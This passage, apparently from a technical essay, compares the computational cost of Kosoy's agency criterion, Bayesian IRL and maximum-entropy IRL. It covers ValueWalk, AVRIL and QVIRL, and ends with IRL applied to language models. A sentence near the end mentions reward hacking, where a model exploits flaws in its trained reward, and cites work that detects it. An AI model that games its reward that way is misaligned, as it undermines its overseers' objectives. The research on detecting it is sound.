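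Maximum-entropy IRL can also reduce the number of draws needed. The observer draws sequences from the maximum-entropy model, which produces good ones much more often than $\xi$ does, and corrects for this by weighting each draw by its probability under $\xi$ divided by its probability under the model. If the model for Count plays R with probability 0.9, about 116 draws give the same accuracy as 9,200 draws from $\xi$. But fitting the model usually requires planning, and avoiding planning is one of the criterion's main advantages.

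Random outcomes add a further error, because the observer can only estimate each policy's value from a limited number of runs. If every estimate under Count is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, the agency score drops from 6.54 to 5.17 bits. This happens because more sequences have eight Rs than have nine or more, so more rise to the agent's score than fall below it.

For some utilities, no algorithm can compare two policies exactly. If two policies have equal values, a computer can calculate both to more and more digits without ever confirming the tie, and ties count toward $p(U)$. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised a similar problem with ADAM. Kosoy didn't think it was necessarily a flaw, and noted that requiring a finite state machine to define the utility can avoid it. The version with limited computation already requires this.

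### Planners with short programs

If $\xi$ favors simple policies, a planner with a short program gets a low agency score however good it is. The reader who raised this objection considered a program that takes a goal $U$ and a time limit $n$ and searches for the best policy it can find in that time. If the search procedure takes $c$ bits, the complexity of the resulting policy $\pi_n$ is at most about

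$$K(U) + K(n) + c.$$

This also limits the agency score, so subtracting $K(U)$ leaves a net score of at most about $K(n)+c$.

A few extra bits can make $n$ enormous. The reader used the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value is 61 at 3 and $2^{2^{2^{65536}}}-3$ at 4. A planner with the second time limit would be far stronger than one with the first, but its net score could be only slightly higher. Another goal $U'$ might give the planner a higher net score. However, the same search procedure aimed at $U'$, with a slightly larger time limit, would probably serve $U'$ at least as well, and then the same limit on the net score applies. The reader expected exceptions, but thought it would be disappointing if the measure worked only because of them.

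In reply, Kosoy called the version without computational limits a toy model and pointed to her earlier measure $C$, which treats a policy as something a program builds before the agent uses it. The program outputs a circuit, and the circuit reads each observation, updates a finite memory and chooses an action. The measure has five costs:

- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which represents the time needed for each decision
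- the depth of the circuit or the logarithm of the number of memory states, whichever is larger, which represents the space needed
- the time the program takes to build the circuit
- the space the program takes to build it.

Kosoy compares the last two to the cost of training a system, and the circuit's costs to the cost of using it afterwards. $C$ is a weighted sum of all five costs, with the times entering as logarithms. She suggests setting the weight on program length to 1.

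Suppose a planner has a 600-bit program, 100 bits of which describe the goal, and it builds its circuit in $2^{1000}$ steps. If only program length counts, its net score can't be much above 500 bits. If each doubling of the time counts as one extra bit, the limit rises to about 1,500, and the planner comes close to it if no policy with a smaller total of program and time bits does as well.

Penalizing running time also makes the measure computable in principle. To find every circuit whose program length and time penalty total at most $B$ bits, one can run all programs of up to $B$ bits and stop each when its total exceeds $B$. If each doubling of the time adds one bit, this takes roughly $B\,2^B$ steps, or 44 trillion for $B=40$. The search is infeasible for $B=1{,}600$. In practice, the observer would know only the good policy with the lowest total found so far, and anyone who discovered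 a faster algorithm could lower the agent's score.

Kosoy lists two open complexity questions. One is how hard it is to compute the score $g$ when one can either query the policy or has a description of it as a program or automaton. The other is how hard it is to produce a policy with a given score. For a realistic version of ADAM, she expects to replace the Solomonoff prior with a "frugal" one that an agent can use efficiently, but this work is unfinished.

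There appears to be no published implementation of Kosoy's criterion and no experiment that uses it. The sampling methods above would work with a small environment and a short list of goals, so an experiment at that scale looks feasible.

### Sampling values instead of rewards

In Bayesian IRL, the observer has to solve a planning problem to find the likelihood of each candidate reward. One standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess at the Q-values and repeatedly improves it in every state. With a discount factor of 0.99, reducing the initial error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 690 rounds of updates. PolicyWalk reduces this work but still has to plan again whenever a change in the rewards makes its current policy suboptimal. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if planning means training a deep neural network, each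 solution can take hours, and the sampler needs thousands of them.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid repeated planning by reversing the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and derives the rewards from them:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

For Count, the Q-values at the first choice are 10 for R and 9 for L, and the best Q-value at the second choice is 9. Subtracting that value from each first-choice Q-value gives rewards of 1 for R and 0 for L, without any planning.

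ValueWalk uses the proposed Q-values to calculate the likelihood and the rewards derived from them to calculate the prior. It also multiplies by a determinant that accounts for the change from rewards to Q-values, though the samples hardly differed when Bajgar and colleagues left it out. Because the posterior calculation is smooth, ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves that still end at probable values.

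The table compares the speed of three samplers in small grid worlds. Successive steps of a random walk resemble each other, so the table gives the time per "effective sample", which carries as much information as one independent draw.

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

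With 144 states, 1,000 effective samples would take PolicyWalk 68 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes. The middle column shows that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and sampling Q-values instead of rewards makes it another 24 times as fast.

ValueWalk can also handle continuous states, by sampling the parameters of a function that approximates the Q-values. On three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, it took 2 to 19 hours. A method without exact sampling took 1 to 5 minutes.

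### Fitting the posterior instead of sampling it

That faster method is Chan and van der Schaar's AVRIL, short for Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning. Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions and look for the member closest to the posterior. In AVRIL, one neural network gives the mean and variance of the reward, and a second gives the Q-values. Training both at once maximizes

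$$\sum_{(s,a)}\log\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}} - D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}) + \lambda\sum\log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big),$$

where $q$ is the fitted distribution over rewards. The first term favors Q-values that predict the agent's actions, and the second keeps the rewards close to the prior. The third makes the two networks consistent, with a weight $\lambda$ that the user chooses. There is no planning problem to solve along the way. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that this makes AVRIL faster than sampling by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples.

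AVRIL learns only one set of Q-values, so it ignores most of the uncertainty about them. In a 3-by-3 grid world with a reward of 10 at the goal and −30 on a dangerous square, AVRIL's posterior assigned extremely low probability to both true rewards. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found a variational method's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing the most informative demonstrations to request.

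*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method called QVIRL. The method fits a joint Gaussian distribution over Q-values, including their correlations, and derives the distribution over rewards from it. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it with a 1961 formula that combines the variables two at a time. It also approximates the average of the softmax over uncertain Q-values.

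The test of QVIRL's accuracy used 100 randomly generated 8-by-8 grid worlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps from an agent with $\beta=2$, and used ValueWalk's samples as the reference. In the table, a policy value of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to optimal behavior.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Value of the policy for the mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
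| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels, which Bajgar and colleagues describe as a first for Bayesian IRL. With 20 demonstrations per game, it averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that returns a single estimate, averaged 20.0 and 740.

The Atari results show that QVIRL can learn good policies in large environments. They don't show that its posterior is accurate there, because no exact sampler can provide a reference. The demonstrations also came from a trained player whose errors followed the softmax model that the method assumes. Outside small environments, the user has to set the relative weight of the prior and the data by hand, so the result is no longer strictly a Bayesian posterior.

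The largest-scale applications of IRL still return a single reward function. Bajgar and colleagues mention route-finding in Google Maps and self-driving cars in heavy traffic as examples.

The observer can also avoid planning by learning from a different kind of data. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) scales Bayesian inference to visual control problems by using people's preferences between trajectories. The likelihood of a preference depends only on each trajectory's total reward, so the observer doesn't need Q-values.

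Choosing what to ask next can also take a lot of computation. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways for a robot to choose a trajectory for a person to critique, in 8-by-8 grid worlds with 48 features. Calculating the expected information from each possible critique took 866 seconds per question. Their own method, which asks about the state where the robot's policy risks the largest loss, took 0.01 seconds, but the robot learned less from each question.

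### Maximum entropy in tables and networks

The soft Bellman equations make the maximum-entropy calculation practical for moderately large tables. With $n$ states, $k$ actions and $H$ time steps, the backward and forward passes together take about $2Hn^2k$ operations if every state can follow every other. Each adjustment of the reward weights requires repeating both passes. For Copy with 1,000 choices, the state only needs to record the step and whether all choices so far have matched, so the computer handles about 2,000 states instead of $2^{1000}$ sequences.

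The Pittsburgh road network had 900,000 transitions. If routes can have up to 500 segments, the two passes take 900 million operations for one destination. With about 1,800 training trips to different destinations, each adjustment of the weights would take more than a trillion operations. That explains why Ziebart and colleagues trained on a limited class of reasonably good routes.

In maximum-entropy IRL, if the reward is a weighted sum of features and actions have deterministic outcomes, the log-likelihood of a trajectory is its reward minus the soft value of the starting state. The reward is linear in the weights and the soft value is convex (its graph curves upward), so the log-likelihood has no local peaks below the highest one, and gradient methods can find the best weights. When outcomes are random, the same holds for the objective that matches expected features. In Bayesian IRL, the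 optimal Q-value replaces the linear term. It is also convex, so the log-likelihood is a difference between two convex functions and can have several peaks.

A neural network reward is not linear, so finding the best solution is no longer guaranteed. The two passes are also impossible in large environments, so neural methods estimate $Z(\theta)$ or the expected features from sampled trajectories. Guided cost learning, for example, trains a policy alongside the reward and samples from it. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023), guided cost learning improves on the sampling efficiency of an earlier neural method that needed a large amount of expert data.

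Adversarial methods train a classifier to distinguish the agent's behavior from an imitator's, while training the imitator to make the two indistinguishable. Chan and van der Schaar explain that this can produce the same policy as maximum-entropy IRL followed by planning, but often takes extensive interaction with the environment. Alternating between training the classifier and the imitator can also be difficult in practice. The classifier doesn't provide a meaningful reward, since it can't tell a perfect imitator from the agent. These methods are therefore more useful for copying behavior than for inferring an agent's goal.

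IQ-Learn avoids adversarial training by learning soft Q-values directly and deriving the reward from them. Chan and van der Schaar object that an observer who has nothing but recorded demonstrations can evaluate a reward derived this way only at the points in the data, and only approximately.

### Recovering rewards from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, too many to list their rewards in a table. The environment model is trivial, though, because each new token is just added to the end of the text.

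This makes it easy to calculate a reward from the model's own probabilities. Without discounting, and with $\beta=1$, the formula for all the rewards behind one noisy policy becomes

$$R(s,a) = \log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - v(s').$$

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, training a language model to reproduce example replies (supervised fine-tuning) optimizes the same objective as a reduced form of IQ-Learn. The paper also shows how to extract a reward for every token, relative to a baseline, from the trained model, and uses those rewards to train the model further.

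The calculation takes little compute, but it doesn't uncover a simple goal behind the model's behavior. When the rewards are summed over a whole reply, the $v$ terms cancel except at the beginning and end. If $v$ is zero at the end, a reply whose three tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a total reward of $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$ plus a constant. In this basic form, the recovered goal is to write whatever the model was likely to write. Like Copy, this goal takes about as many bits to describe as the policy, so Kosoy's complexity penalty would cancel its agency score.

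Researchers have also applied AVRIL's objective to language models. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes that the reward keeps changing while AVRIL fits Q-values to it. *X-KD* (2026), on training one language model to reproduce another's behavior, identifies a related weakness. The term that predicts actions doesn't depend on the reward, so only the third term connects the reward to the predicted actions.

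Other researchers want to use IRL to inspect what a model has learned. Training on human feedback produces a reward function that is hard to interpret, and *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using IRL to reconstruct the objectives implicit in the behavior people provide. *IR³* (2026) uses a form of IRL to detect and reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward it was trained on.

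The table separates what a computer can calculate exactly from what it can only approximate and what no algorithm can compute.

| Method | Exact in small cases | Approximate in large cases | Uncomputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's criterion | $p(U)$, by counting policies | $p(U)$, by sampling or splitting; $K(U)$, by program length in a restricted language | $K(U)$; a $\xi$ weighted by true description complexity; some ties between policies |
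| Kosoy's measure with limited computation | The cost $C$, by exhaustive search | The cost of the cheapest good policy found so far | Nothing, if time has a price and finite state machines define the goals and environments |
| Bayesian IRL | The likelihood of each reward, by planning | The posterior, by sampling or variational fitting | Nothing, unless the prior uses $K(U)$ |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | The policy for each reward, by two passes; the best weights for linear rewards, to any desired accuracy | Expected features, by sampling; neural rewards, without a guarantee of finding the best | Nothing, unless the observer adds a prior that uses $K(U)$ |
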